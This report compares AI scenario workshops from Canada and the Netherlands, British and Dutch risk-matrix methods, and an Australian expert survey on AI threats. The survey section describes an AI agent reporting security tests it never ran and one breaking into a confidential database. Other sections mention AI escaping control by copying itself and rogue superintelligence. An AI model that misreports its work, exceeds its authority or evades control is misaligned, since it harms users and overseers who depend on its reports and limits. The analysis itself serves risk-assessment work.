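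The Canadian uncertainties all describe the frontier, over which Canada has very little influence. None of them covers whether Canadians can use the best models or depend on them. The Dutch uncertainties concern the Netherlands' relation to the frontier, where a government without a developer has decisions to make. On this point the Dutch choice is clearly better for a national risk assessment, although the Canadian one is better for identifying dangers that would affect every country.

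### The five Canadian scenarios

Workshop participants cannot discuss 30 scenarios in a day, so organisers have to choose a few. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain how they chose five, which is helpful because the choice largely determines what findings a workshop can produce.

They mostly chose extreme scenarios because they considered these harder to deal with and neglected by governments. They merged the plateau with fast development, since nobody living through a plateau could be sure it would last. They skipped AGI because they expect it to turn into superintelligence almost at once, when many copies run in parallel at high speed. They included superintelligence under human control, although they think such control is highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

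| Scenario for 2030 | What the organisers assumed | Main dangers | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is only slightly better than in 2026, but more reliable and in use almost everywhere | Misuse by criminals and terrorists; cheap autonomous weapons | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | AI outperforms people at many computer tasks, and a leap to AGI could come at any time | Economic upheaval, accidents in critical systems, and people gradually losing their say in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
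| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences, each under its owner's control | War between the owners | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under its owner's control | Lasting tyranny by whoever controls it | International cooperation to make it serve everyone |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody controls | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent its development |

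The team split Hypercompetition into one version with private companies and another with rival states, and Hyperpower into an American and a Chinese version. Five of the seven discussions therefore had superintelligence by 2030 as a premise.

The selected scenarios mention only in passing, under Precarious Precipice, an AI agent that is far from superintelligent but escapes its operator's control. For the weaker systems, the organisers preferred controllable versions, since control seems easier below AGI. Yet an uncontrolled agent of this kind could seriously damage a power grid or a bank, and most governments would have a better chance of preparing for it than for a rogue superintelligence.

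Across the scenarios, Cass-Beggs and da Mota identify six security risks:

- Malicious groups could use AI for physical attacks or cyberattacks.
- A country that adopts AI too slowly could decline economically and militarily.
- A country that adopts it too widely could gradually displace people from decision-making.
- Competition between AI superpowers could lead to war.
- One unconstrained actor could use AI to impose a global tyranny.
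- A rogue superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence.

Reducing either the second or the third risk tends to worsen the other, and the authors doubt that any country could balance the two alone while its competitors press ahead.

They divide their recommendations into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The no-regrets measures include better incident monitoring, protection for whistleblowers, support for displaced workers and stronger defences against cyberattacks and new pathogens. The necessary bets include emergency plans for a rogue superintelligence and the ability, probably through an international agreement, to stop anyone from creating superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

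Planners normally carry out no-regrets measures first and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it may be necessary to implement both the measures and the bets as soon as possible. They call the costs relatively modest but give no figures. Some bets also contradict one another. They suggest removing regulations that hold back adoption for the AI Stall scenario, but joint international limits on overall adoption for the Precarious Precipice scenario. A government can't fully do both at once, so it still has to judge which scenario is more likely.

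### The three Dutch scenarios

Clingendael was less selective. It dropped only the future that most resembled the present, in which the Netherlands has little access to the latest AI and AI develops less disruptively. It kept the other three as its "Plausible Tomorrows".

In the first scenario, open models dominate, and terrorists and activists have nearly the same tools as states. A swarm of AI-navigated drones sets fire to five container ships in the port of Rotterdam, and the police don't know who sent it. Fake videos circulate on a massive scale before the 2029 European elections.

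In the second scenario, AI agents are capable and competition is fierce. Google's parent company Alphabet tries to take over rAIdar, a fictional Dutch maker of radar software, and the Dutch government blocks the deal because its armed forces have become a customer. Hospitals work faster, but many junior lawyers and programmers lose their jobs. A new weapon from the United Arab Emirates suddenly makes Western air defences look outdated.

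In the third, only the United States and China have advanced AI. President Trump threatens to cut the EU off from American AI unless it gives up Chinese technology and most of its AI rules, and the EU complies. By 2029 European countries rely on American systems for much of daily life, and a surge in electricity demand causes a blackout that lasts for days.

These stories are much easier to picture than "uncontrollable, single actor, exponential growth". A port manager can read the Rotterdam scene and say what would happen next. But a story can also contradict the assumptions it was built on. The first scenario comes from the part of the diagram in which AI does not gain a larger role in daily life, yet its opening paragraph assumes widespread adoption. Checking the story against those assumptions before publication would have caught this.

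The Dutch scenarios are extreme compared with the present, but milder than the Canadian ones. Dutch officials can respond to a drone attack by regulating drones, and Gomes and colleagues recommend licences, registration and virtual no-fly zones. The Canadian scenarios cover dangers that few ministries study, but officials could do far less about them on their own authority. For a first workshop, the Dutch approach is probably more useful, with the most extreme Canadian scenario as a supplement.

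### Working out the national consequences

After each story, Gomes and colleagues analyse what it would mean for the Netherlands and then estimate its impact on the six national security interests.

| Scenario | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models everywhere | International legal order | The other five interests | None |
| Fierce competition | None | Territory, physical safety and the economy | Ecology, social and political stability, and the international legal order |
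| Dependence on a superpower | None | None | All six interests |

The impact on every interest rises or stays the same from the first scenario to the third, so the third has the largest impact whatever weight a government gives to each interest. But the team gave no likelihoods with its ratings and did not define low, medium and high. A reader can't check, for example, why it rated the harm to physical safety from explosions in Rotterdam as only medium. A scenario with a high impact on all six interests also doesn't help a ministry decide which interest to protect first.

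Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't include a comparable step for Canada. The economic and security implications they describe would apply to almost any country, and their most important recommendations require agreement between the United States and China. They advise other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the AI powers could join later. That is reasonable diplomatic advice, but it doesn't help Canadian officials work out which of their country's services would fail first.

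Organisers can get more practical answers by asking people from each sector what would stop working on the first day, after a week and after a month. They can also combine scenarios. For example, Dutch hospitals might automate triage, as in the second scenario, and then lose access to the American model behind it, as the threat in the third implies. The important question then is how many staff can still do triage by hand. Canadian participants warned more generally that deep automation would destroy people's knowledge of manual work.

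### Separating the participants' views from the organisers'

It takes some work to find out what the experts at the Canadian workshop concluded. Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted the main part of their report from the background paper, and only the appendix summarises the discussions. The executive summary draws on both the main part and the appendix.

The workshop's "overarching finding" was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. But the organisers had told most of the discussion groups to assume superintelligence, so participants could discuss what it might lead to but did not test whether governments should expect it. The case for preparing depends on the 5% argument and on expert opinion from outside the workshop.

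The executive summary also lists recommendations that participants raised, including one to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. The closest passage in the appendix is narrower. The group on rogue superintelligence concluded that nothing justified the risk of developing superintelligence without control, and wanted international agreements to prevent it. Someone may have proposed the broader ban during the day, but the appendix does not show that participants generally supported it.

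Other parts of the appendix differ more clearly from the organisers' text and are the most informative. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it dangerous for any single actor to control a superintelligence, and doubt that even established democracies have strong enough checks and balances. But in the group that discussed a Chinese superintelligence, some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", while several regarded the United States as an ally whose values would reduce the danger. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested that Canada should hope to be on America's good side.

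Another group discussed an American superintelligence that same day and was far less reassured. It named nuclear confrontation as the main risk and thought a military coup in the United States was possible. A Canadian minister would want to know which of these views most of the officials shared, but the appendix doesn't report a vote or count.

Participants also questioned whether a superintelligence would be unbeatable. The organisers wrote that once a rogue superintelligence can outthink humanity, it is most likely too late to stop it. In the closing session, several people wanted to look for weaknesses instead of assuming that it would be superior in every field. Others thought that emotional relationships between people and AI systems could make individuals and whole societies vulnerable. The organisers had mentioned personal companionship only as one area where limits might be needed.

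It is unclear whether some ideas came from the organisers or the participants. Both the organisers' text and the appendix recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection and secure archives of knowledge. The participants may have taken these from the background paper, or the organisers may have added them afterwards. Readers can't tell from the published text, because it cites works that appeared after the workshop and so differs from what participants read in March 2025. Publishing the original background paper as an annex would have let readers check.

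To record disagreement properly, someone in each group should write down the strongest objection, the reasons for it and roughly how many people shared it. Participants should check these notes before the organisers write their summary. CIGI let participants comment on a draft, but warns that the final text may not reflect all their views.

### Publishing the results

A public report lets outsiders find mistakes and ministries without security clearance use the findings, but a confidential one can name the hospitals, ports and suppliers most at risk. Organisers can do both by publishing the main text and restricting access to an annex.

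Publishing quickly matters more for AI than for most subjects. Clingendael took about six months to publish. CIGI took at least ten, since its report cites a paper from February 2026. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as the British AI Security Institute estimates, it grows almost threefold in six months and almost sixfold in ten.

Part of the Precarious Precipice, the middle Canadian scenario, is already out of date. In it, AI agents in 2030 complete coding and engineering tasks that take experts hours or days. By the spring of 2026, the strongest models in METR's tests succeeded about half the time at tasks that take people 16 hours. An agent that fails half the time is less useful than the one in the scenario, but officials should no longer expect this ability to arrive only in 2030. Because scenarios can date this quickly, organisers could publish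 brief notes within two weeks of the workshop and polish the report later.

Readers easily mistake scenarios for forecasts, even when the organisers warn against it. The Clingendael Institute distinguishes what could happen from what will happen, and considers forecasting impossible in a field that moves as fast as AI. But its scenarios contain dates and figures that look like predictions. Its analysis of the second scenario cites unnamed studies for the prediction that up to half of white-collar jobs may disappear before 2035. A hurried reader can't tell whether those studies are real or part of the story. Anyone who repeats such a number in a ministerial briefing without naming the scenario is already treating it as a forecast. Organisers can guard against this by marking invented facts in the text, as Gomes and colleagues did with a footnote explaining that rAIdar is fictional.

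Neither workshop ranked AI risks in a way that would let a government compare them with floods or pandemics. The Canadian appendix lists six to eight main risks for each discussion without ranking them. This is normal for foresight work, which aims to widen people's thinking, but it often leaves officials with longer lists than they had before. In the last half hour, the organisers could ask each participant to privately divide 100 points among the risks, and publish the averages and the spread. Those who later score the risks would then know where to start, although the points would not measure likelihood or severity.

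### Other formats

A day of discussion suits officials who need to understand a problem together. Other formats have different strengths.

In role-play games such as *Intelligence Rising*, participants play governments and AI companies and respond to one another's moves, which makes games a good way to explore rivalry. In the Canadian workshop, for example, participants imagined that a country might pretend to destroy its superintelligence and continue in secret. In a game, the other side would have to decide whether to believe it. Organisers have less control over the outcome than in a workshop with finished scenarios, but the rules reflect the designers' assumptions about how AI develops. A single game also shows only one possible course of events, so organisers would have to run it many times, with different players, before they could treat a repeated outcome as more than coincidence.

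**Desk research with expert advice.** The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, looked for good practice in scenario-making, gathered material on what drives advanced AI and consulted experts to test its assumptions. It stresses that its scenarios are not predictions and that its approach may not suit other studies. A small government could use this format when it can't spare 30 people for a day-long workshop. The scenarios will probably be more consistent because fewer people write them, but the officials who have to act on them will have learned less.

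*On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026) describes a workshop on AI over the next ten years, in which groups of five each developed a dystopian, utopian or ambivalent scenario. Hermann guided the utopian group, although she had always been somewhat sceptical of utopias, and the exercise left participants hopeful. This is one facilitator's account, and it concerns people's feelings more than the quality of their ideas. It is still a useful correction to the Canadian approach, because a workshop that discusses mostly catastrophes will produce mostly catastrophic scenarios, and officials may overlook opportunities that are also relevant to the decision.

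**Working with citizens.** Cass-Beggs and da Mota sensibly suggest that, in regulating advanced AI, scientists and other experts should estimate a system's benefits and risks, while citizens and civil society help decide how much risk is acceptable. Organisers should therefore leave experts to judge whether a model can break into hospital computers. They can ask lay participants whether people would accept longer waiting times in exchange for hospitals that can work without AI, a question on which patients and nurses have at least as much to say as engineers.

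*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, proposes using an AI model to simulate a panel of experts. The paper deals mainly with scenarios for the transition to net-zero emissions. It criticises ordinary scenario-making as expensive, sometimes inconsistent, sometimes short of diverse perspectives and rarely stress-tested. The mismatch in the first Dutch scenario suggests that the criticism about consistency is fair. A simulated panel could check a draft for contradictions overnight, but it could not replace participants with local knowledge, such as a hospital manager who knows that the backup system is broken.

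### Evidence on whether foresight improves decisions

Participants often leave a workshop satisfied, but this is weak evidence that it will improve decisions, because people can also enjoy workshops that have no practical effect. Several people in Ottawa said it was the first time such different perspectives on AI had come together, and they hoped the discussions would continue. New contacts between an intelligence service and AI researchers may still be valuable in a crisis.

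Use by decision-makers is somewhat stronger evidence. Early in 2026, members of the Dutch parliament asked which risks of increasingly independent AI assistants the government considered most urgent. The minister's reply in April (Aerdts, 2026) referred to *Zicht op de Digitale Toekomst* (View of the Digital Future), a forecast that TNO had made at a former state secretary's request. This shows that foresight work reached the minister and was used in an answer to parliament, but not that it changed any government decision.

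The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is closer to a real test. Seven months earlier, Gomes and colleagues had published a scenario in which Washington threatens to cut Europe off from American AI. Many details differed. The scenario's ultimatum concerned Chinese technology and led to lasting dependence, while the actual restrictions came without notice and ended fairly soon. But the basic mechanism, an American decision that removes access to important models, was the same.

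A government that had worked through this scenario should have known which services depended on a single American model and what could replace it. But in August the state secretary left this planning to the operators of vital infrastructure. The study may have had effects that outsiders can't see, especially since an intelligence service commissioned it. On the public evidence, the scenario was roughly right about the danger, but it is hard to find preparations that followed from it.

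A government could test the value of its next workshop fairly cheaply. Beforehand, it would ask participants which measures they would fund first and why, and ask the same of a similar group of officials who would only read the background paper. It would ask both groups again a month later, and after a year it would check what their ministries had funded. If the two groups changed their minds in similar ways, the paper accounted for most of the change, and the government could save the cost of another workshop.

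## Scoring likelihood and severity in a national risk assessment

Officials can use a national risk assessment to compare AI scenarios from a workshop with other threats, such as floods. The assessment scores each threat for likelihood and harm, then plots the two scores on a grid called a risk matrix. Britain and the Netherlands developed such methods mainly for threats with a long historical record. In 2025 an Australian charity adapted the British method to AI, and its results show how much a ranking can depend on the rule used to produce it.

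### Choosing a reasonable worst case

Before scoring a threat, assessors have to decide which version of it they mean. Most cyberattacks on hospitals delay some appointments, but the worst imaginable one would close every hospital in the country. If one ministry scored the ordinary version of its threat and another scored the worst imaginable version, their scores would not be comparable.

British officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. Under government guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this scenario should be a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk", drawn from sources such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the department responsible for a risk also scores it.

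In the hospital example from the first section, a reasonable worst case would be an attack that reaches all 40 hospitals with the flawed software. An attack that also destroys every backup is conceivable, but an official would probably discard it as too unlikely.

Choosing which scenario to score is harder for AI threats, because many of them have no precedent. One official might describe loss of control as an AI agent shutting down a power company for a day, and another might describe it as human extinction. Both could defend their choice, and that choice would largely determine the score.

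### The British scales

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the chance that the worst-case scenario occurs at least once within a set period. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2023) uses a period of two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, and five years for all others. Officials score impact in seven categories, including human welfare, the economy, essential services and the environment, and combine these scores into one.

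| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The two scores are independent, so an unlikely disaster can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. For both likelihood and deaths, each band limit is five times the one below it. Bands this wide suit threats that nobody can estimate precisely. On an earlier British matrix, an earthquake scored 1 for impact, a wildfire 2, a drought 3, coastal flooding 4 and a pandemic 5.

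The length of the assessment period can change a risk's likelihood score. If the hospital attack has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, it has a 19% chance of happening within two years and a 41% chance within five. It would score 4 over the two-year period used for malicious risks, but 5 over five years. If experts can only say that the yearly chance is between 1% and 30%, the two-year chance is between 2% and 51%, and the score could be 3, 4 or 5.

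Words convey likelihood less reliably than numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* labels a likelihood of 5–25% "highly unlikely". The Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts a pandemic in that band, but *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, describes a pandemic as having a high likelihood. A minister who heard only the words would think the two descriptions referred to very different risks.

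### Where the Dutch method differs

Dutch analysts also score scenarios for likelihood and impact on five-step scales from A to E. They break down the six national security interests into more specific criteria.

| National interest | What the analysts score |
|---|---|
| Territorial security | Damage to Dutch or allied territory, to the country's international position and to its digital space |
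| Physical safety | Deaths; serious injuries and chronic illness; lack of basic necessities |
| Economic security | Financial costs; damage to the strength of the economy |
| Ecological security | Lasting damage to nature and the environment |
| Social and political stability | Disruption of daily life; damage to democracy and the rule of law; social impact, such as fear and anger |
| International legal order | Damage to norms of sovereignty, human rights, international economic rules and international institutions |

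These criteria suit AI fairly well, because several of the risks on the Dutch list might cause no deaths. A disinformation campaign that undermined an election would score high on damage to democracy even if it killed no one and caused little financial loss. The British categories also go beyond deaths and money, but they don't score damage to democracy separately.

The Dutch five-year period also applies to malicious threats, which Britain assesses over a shorter period, so a criminal attack using AI has more time to occur in the Dutch assessment. Dutch analysts also wrote an average of about two scenarios per threat category, which lets them score mild and severe versions of the same threat separately. Under the British method, analysts generally score one worst case per risk.

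The top band for deaths starts at 10,000 on the Dutch scale and 1,000 on the British one, although the Netherlands has about a quarter of Britain's population. Disasters that kill 2,000 and 20,000 people therefore fall in the same band on the British scale but in different bands on the Dutch one.

### The Australian AI Legislation Stress Test

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, wanted to pause plans for mandatory AI rules until someone had worked out which risks existing regulators could not handle. Good Ancestors, a charity, presented its AI Legislation Stress Test as an answer. It surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs later that month, defines them as follows:

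- **Unreliable agent actions:** an AI agent pursues the goal its user intended but does so incompetently. For example, it reports security tests that it never ran.
- **Unauthorised agent actions:** a competent agent pursues a goal its user did not intend, or exceeds its authority. Asked for market research, it breaks into a confidential database.
- **Open-weight misuse:** people remove the safeguards from a published model and use it to do harm.
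- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** a model gives people specialised knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.
- **Loss of control:** an AI system escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself.

The five threat categories overlap. If a terrorist strips the safeguards from an open-weight model to get help with a biological weapon, the attack falls under both open-weight misuse and access to dangerous capabilities. Adding up the harm from all five categories would therefore count some attacks twice.

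For each threat, the experts judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it occurred. A threat reaches the moderate level if it causes about nine deaths, 18 casualties or AU$20 million in economic cost. The economic threshold is low for a whole country, and a single bad software failure at a bank could pass it without hurting anyone. This probably helps explain why so many experts thought harm from unreliable agents was likely.

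| Threat | Moderate or greater harm is likely (55% or more) | Harm would be at least "significant" | Harm would be "catastrophic" | Government measures are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | not stated | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
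| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

The experts' median likelihood rating was "likely or probable" for unreliable agents and open-weight misuse. It was one step lower, a "realistic" probability of 40–50%, for unauthorised actions and access to dangerous capabilities, and 10–20% for loss of control. The median severity rating was "catastrophic" for loss of control and "severe" for access to dangerous capabilities.

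Some of these differences are tiny. Open-weight misuse has a higher median likelihood than unauthorised actions because 52% of the 64 experts called harm from it likely, compared with 47% for unauthorised actions, a difference of about three people.

The Australian survey uses the same death thresholds as Britain but labels them differently. Nine to 40 deaths is "moderate" in the Australian survey and "limited" in Britain, where "moderate" means 41 to 200. "Catastrophic" starts at more than 1,000 deaths in both, even though Australia has about 40% of Britain's population. An international expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives more than one million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, so its results need careful conversion before comparison with the Australian ones.

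### What the organiser's interests mean for the results

Good Ancestors campaigns for the policies that the survey appears to support. The first two recommendations in its submission are an Australian AI safety institute, which the government announced in November 2025, and an Australian AI act. The charity also volunteers its expertise to the Australians for AI Safety campaign, according to its *Our work*. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the campaign rated the parties on the same two policies before the 2025 federal election.

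This casts the most doubt on the finding that 78% to 93% of the experts called government measures inadequate, though it does not make the numbers false. The press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), describes the experts as coming from top universities, law firms and AI labs, but does not explain how the organisers recruited them or how many people declined. People who think existing law works well have less reason to take part in a survey about its gaps. The survey also included no other threat for comparison. If the same 64 people had also called flood defences inadequate, the result would be weaker evidence about AI policy.

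The survey cannot show that Australia handles AI risks badly in general, because all five threats come from general-purpose AI, for which no Australian regulator had clear responsibility. Its organisers do not claim otherwise. They open their article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), by conceding that existing regulators have most AI risks under control. That concession deserves some weight because it does not help their campaign.

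Comparisons between the five threats are more trustworthy than the overall level of alarm, because the same experts answered every question. The experts were evidently not just repeating the organising charity's views, since they rated loss of control the least likely of the five, while the charity names misuse and loss of control as the key risks from AI.

The organisers presented one result more strongly to the press than in the submission. According to Australians for AI Safety, 42% of the experts thought that access to dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm "unless Government puts effective regulation in place". In the submission, the same 42% estimated that the harm would be catastrophic if it happened, with no condition about regulation.

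### Why the organisers' accounts name different top threats

The submission to Home Affairs called open-weight misuse and unreliable agents the most likely threats, and loss of control the most dangerous. Twelve days later, The Strategist named access to dangerous capabilities as the experts' top priority. The two accounts are compatible because they report answers to different questions in the same survey.

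| Rule for choosing the top threat | Threat that comes first |
|---|---|
| Highest median likelihood | Unreliable agent actions and open-weight misuse |
| Most experts expecting at least significant harm if it occurs | Access to dangerous capabilities |
| Highest median severity | Loss of control |
| Most experts calling government measures inadequate | Loss of control |
| The experts' policy priority | Access to dangerous capabilities |

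Access to dangerous capabilities ranks fourth by the share of experts who think harm is likely, and third by the share who think measures are inadequate. Making it the top priority is still reasonable, because it combines a fairly high likelihood with severe harm, whereas each of the other threats is weaker on one of the two. Experts may also have considered how much a government could do about it. The press release calls it their "top policy priority", which is a judgement about where to act and can differ from where the danger is greatest.

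A minister might start with loss of control after reading only the submission, but with dangerous capabilities after reading only the article. Any government that publishes a ranking should therefore include the rule it used to produce the ranking.

### Working out the expected deaths

A natural way to rank the risks is to multiply likelihood by severity, as in the hospital example. The Strategist puts the likelihood of access to dangerous capabilities at 40–50% and the toll at 201 to 1,000 deaths, so the product ranges from about 80 deaths (0.4 × 201) to 500 (0.5 × 1,000). Loss of control has a likelihood of 10–20% and a toll of more than 1,000 deaths. Its product starts at 100 deaths (0.1 × 1,000) and has no maximum, because the catastrophic band has no upper limit.

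The ranking therefore depends on how many people a catastrophic loss of control would kill, which the bands do not specify. At the midpoint of each range, access to dangerous capabilities causes 0.45 × 600 = 270 expected deaths. Loss of control reaches the same figure if it would kill 1,800 people (0.15 × 1,800 = 270). If it would kill more than 5,000, it ranks first even with the lowest likelihood in its range and the highest likelihood and death toll for dangerous capabilities.

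Many people who worry about loss of control have far larger death tolls in mind. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance that such a disaster, if it happened, would kill all of Australia's roughly 28 million people. That possibility alone adds 280,000 deaths to the average toll, a gap that no plausible figure for the other four threats would close. Another expert might think the toll would be about 1,500. Both would tick "catastrophic", and the survey would record them as agreeing.

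The median is also sensitive to a few experts' answers. Loss of control has a catastrophic median because 54% of the experts chose that band. If three or four of them had chosen "severe" instead, the median would probably have dropped to severe and the product to between 20 and 200 deaths. That range overlaps with the 80 to 500 for dangerous capabilities but is lower at both ends. If about six more experts had chosen "catastrophic" for dangerous capabilities, the product for that threat would have had no upper limit either.

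None of these products is an expected value in the strict sense, for three reasons.

The likelihood and severity answers describe different events. The experts estimated the chance of at least moderate harm, which can mean nine deaths, and judged severity in a separate question. The 40–50% figure is therefore not the chance of an event that kills 201 to 1,000 people, although the article reads that way. If an expert gives a 45% chance of at least moderate harm and thinks one such case in ten would kill more than 200 people, the chance of the deadlier event is 4.5%. On the British scale, that lowers the likelihood score from 5 to 3.

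Using medians discards the extremes and the links between each expert's answers. Suppose three experts estimate likelihoods of 10%, 20% and 50%, and death tolls of 10, 100 and 10,000. The medians are 20% and 100 deaths, so their product is 20 expected deaths. If one expert gives both of the lowest estimates and another gives both of the highest, the experts' own products are 1, 20 and 5,000, which average 1,674. If those two experts swap death tolls, the products are 5, 20 and 1,000, which average 342. The medians are the same in both cases. To calculate the average, the organisers would need numbers instead of bands, and would have to multiply each expert's likelihood by the same expert's death toll before averaging.

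The likelihood covers five years, but The Strategist gives the deaths per year. If the harm is a single event, the range of 80 to 500 expected deaths is a total for the five years, equivalent to 16 to 100 a year. If the harm continues once it starts, and is equally likely to start at any time, it would last an average of two and a half years within the period, and the five-year total would be about 200 to 1,250. A reader who mistakes the five-year likelihood for a yearly one would get a total of 400 to 2,500. The largest five-year total is more than 30 times the smallest, although all of them come from the same survey answers.

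A better questionnaire would describe one scenario per threat. Respondents would estimate how likely each scenario is within five years and give low, middle and high estimates of the total deaths over the same period. This would take longer to answer, but anyone could check the arithmetic.

### Is loss of control comparable to a pandemic?

The Strategist uses the British national risk assessment as a benchmark because, it notes, Australia has none of its own. It concludes that loss of control over AI is comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence.

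The threat's likelihood of 10–20% falls within the British band of 5–25%, and its median severity is catastrophic. The Cabinet Office gave a pandemic the same likelihood band and severity in 2026, so both threats belong in the same cell of the matrix.

The two likelihoods are not directly comparable, because the British figure is the chance of the pandemic scenario itself, while the Australian figure is the chance that loss of control causes at least moderate harm. Experts who expect nine deaths do not necessarily expect 1,000. A comparison with the pandemic would require asking experts for the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, which could not be higher than the current figure and would probably be lower.

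The top impact band covers an even wider range. The pandemic scenario in the Cabinet Office's 2023 register involves up to 840,000 deaths in Britain, 840 times the band's minimum. Adjusted for population, that would be about 340,000 deaths in Australia. A loss of control that killed 2,000 Australians, 170 times fewer, would fall in the same cell as that pandemic, as would one that killed everybody.

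The evidence behind the scores also differs. The world has had five well-known pandemics since 1918. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any five years is about 20%, which gives officials a rough check on their estimate, although most of those pandemics were milder than the British worst case. Officials have no comparable record for checking estimates of loss of control. Eight months before the Australian survey came out, the Dutch intelligence services had said there was a very small chance that loss of control would affect national security. The Australian experts may have been better informed than the Dutch services, or more worried.

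The paper also claims that all five AI threats exceed more traditional ones, such as terrorist attacks on public transport. But the AI threats look more likely in this comparison partly because the Australian experts judged them over five years, while British officials judge terrorism over two. If the yearly chance stays constant, a likelihood of 40–50% over five years becomes 18–24% over two. Access to dangerous capabilities, which mostly concerns malicious people, would then score 4 for likelihood instead of 5.

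British officials listed AI among the chronic risks, which build up over time, and left it off the 2023 matrix, where they scored emergencies. That treatment makes sense for some AI risks, such as people gradually losing the ability to do a job without AI. A sudden cyberattack with AI tools fits the matrix much better.

Officials could still make a fair comparison with pandemics by asking experts how likely a specific loss-of-control scenario is within five years. In one such scenario, an AI system copies itself across Australian networks, disrupts hospitals and payments for two weeks, and contributes to more than 1,000 deaths. Even a 1% likelihood would score 2 or 3 on the British scale, well within the range of risks that governments prepare for, so the case for preparing does not depend on the comparison.

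### The faults of risk matrices

Some of these problems come from the Australian questionnaire, but others affect any risk matrix. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the main ones in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, and showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

The British bands can rank one threat above another whose expected death toll is more than three times as large. Suppose one threat has a 24% chance of killing 1,000 people, an expected toll of 240, and another has a 6% chance of killing 1,100, an expected toll of 66. Both score 4 for likelihood, but the second scores 5 for impact and the first only 4, so the matrix ranks the second higher. Cox found that such errors are worst when the more severe risks tend to be the less likely ones. Loss of control fits this pattern in the Australian survey, with the highest median severity and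 the lowest likelihood.

Officials often make the problem worse by multiplying the two scores. With the Australian medians, access to dangerous capabilities gets 5 × 4 = 20 on the British scale and loss of control gets 4 × 5 = 20. The tie is meaningless because the scores are only labels for bands. Since each British limit is five times the one below it, adding the scores tracks the expected toll more closely than multiplying them. A threat that scores 3 and 3 has a fairly similar expected toll to one that scores 5 and 1, but multiplication gives them 9 and 5.

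A single point on the matrix also hides disagreement. If half the experts think a threat is nearly impossible and the other half think it is nearly certain, a point in the middle matches neither group's view. This matters more for AI than for floods, because decades of measurements help flood experts agree.

### Why governments still use them

The strongest argument for a matrix is that it requires each department to write down a scenario, choose a time period and defend its scores to people who know other risks. A health ministry that rates an AI-assisted biological attack as catastrophic must explain how many people would die and how, and other experts can then challenge the explanation. Without a common format, funding would tend to go to the ministry with the most persuasive minister.

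A matrix also suits the decisions many governments use it for. According to the Cabinet Office, Britain maintains core capabilities, such as national stockpiles and expert response teams, that help in any emergency. To decide whether hospitals need emergency power, officials need to know that several serious threats, including floods and cyberattacks, could cut the electricity, but not whether an AI-assisted cyberattack ranks seventh or ninth. Small errors in the ranking do little damage in such decisions, but they matter far more when a government uses the ranking to divide a fixed budget.

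Estimating every risk in expected deaths or dollars instead would avoid the false ties and reversals, but nobody can justify such an estimate for loss of control to within a factor of ten. A precise-looking figure could mislead a minister more than a band would. Expected deaths also leave out damage to democracy and dependence on foreign suppliers, which the Dutch criteria try to score.

A government that wants to put AI on its matrix can keep the format and fix the worst faults with two small changes. It can draw each threat as a box that covers the range of expert answers, so that officials can see at once when a threat's place in the ranking is uncertain. For the hospital attack, with its yearly likelihood of 1% to 30%, the box would stretch across three likelihood bands. The government can also split the top impact band at 10,000, 100,000 and one million deaths.

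## Using international expert rankings and adjusting them to one country

A country that wants its own ranking of AI risks needs many kinds of specialists, and small countries don't have enough of them. In one recent international study, even the risk with the fewest qualified raters, environmental harm, had 34. Slovenia or New Zealand would struggle to find 34 people who study the environmental effects of AI, and would then need a similar group for every other risk on the list.

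Starting from a global ranking saves a country most of the work of producing its own. This makes sense because much of the hazard is the same everywhere. For example, a model that can find flaws in Canadian software can also find them in Dutch software. But exposure and vulnerability differ between countries, so officials have to adjust the ranking before they use it, and the adjustment can reverse the order of the risks.

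### How a Delphi study works

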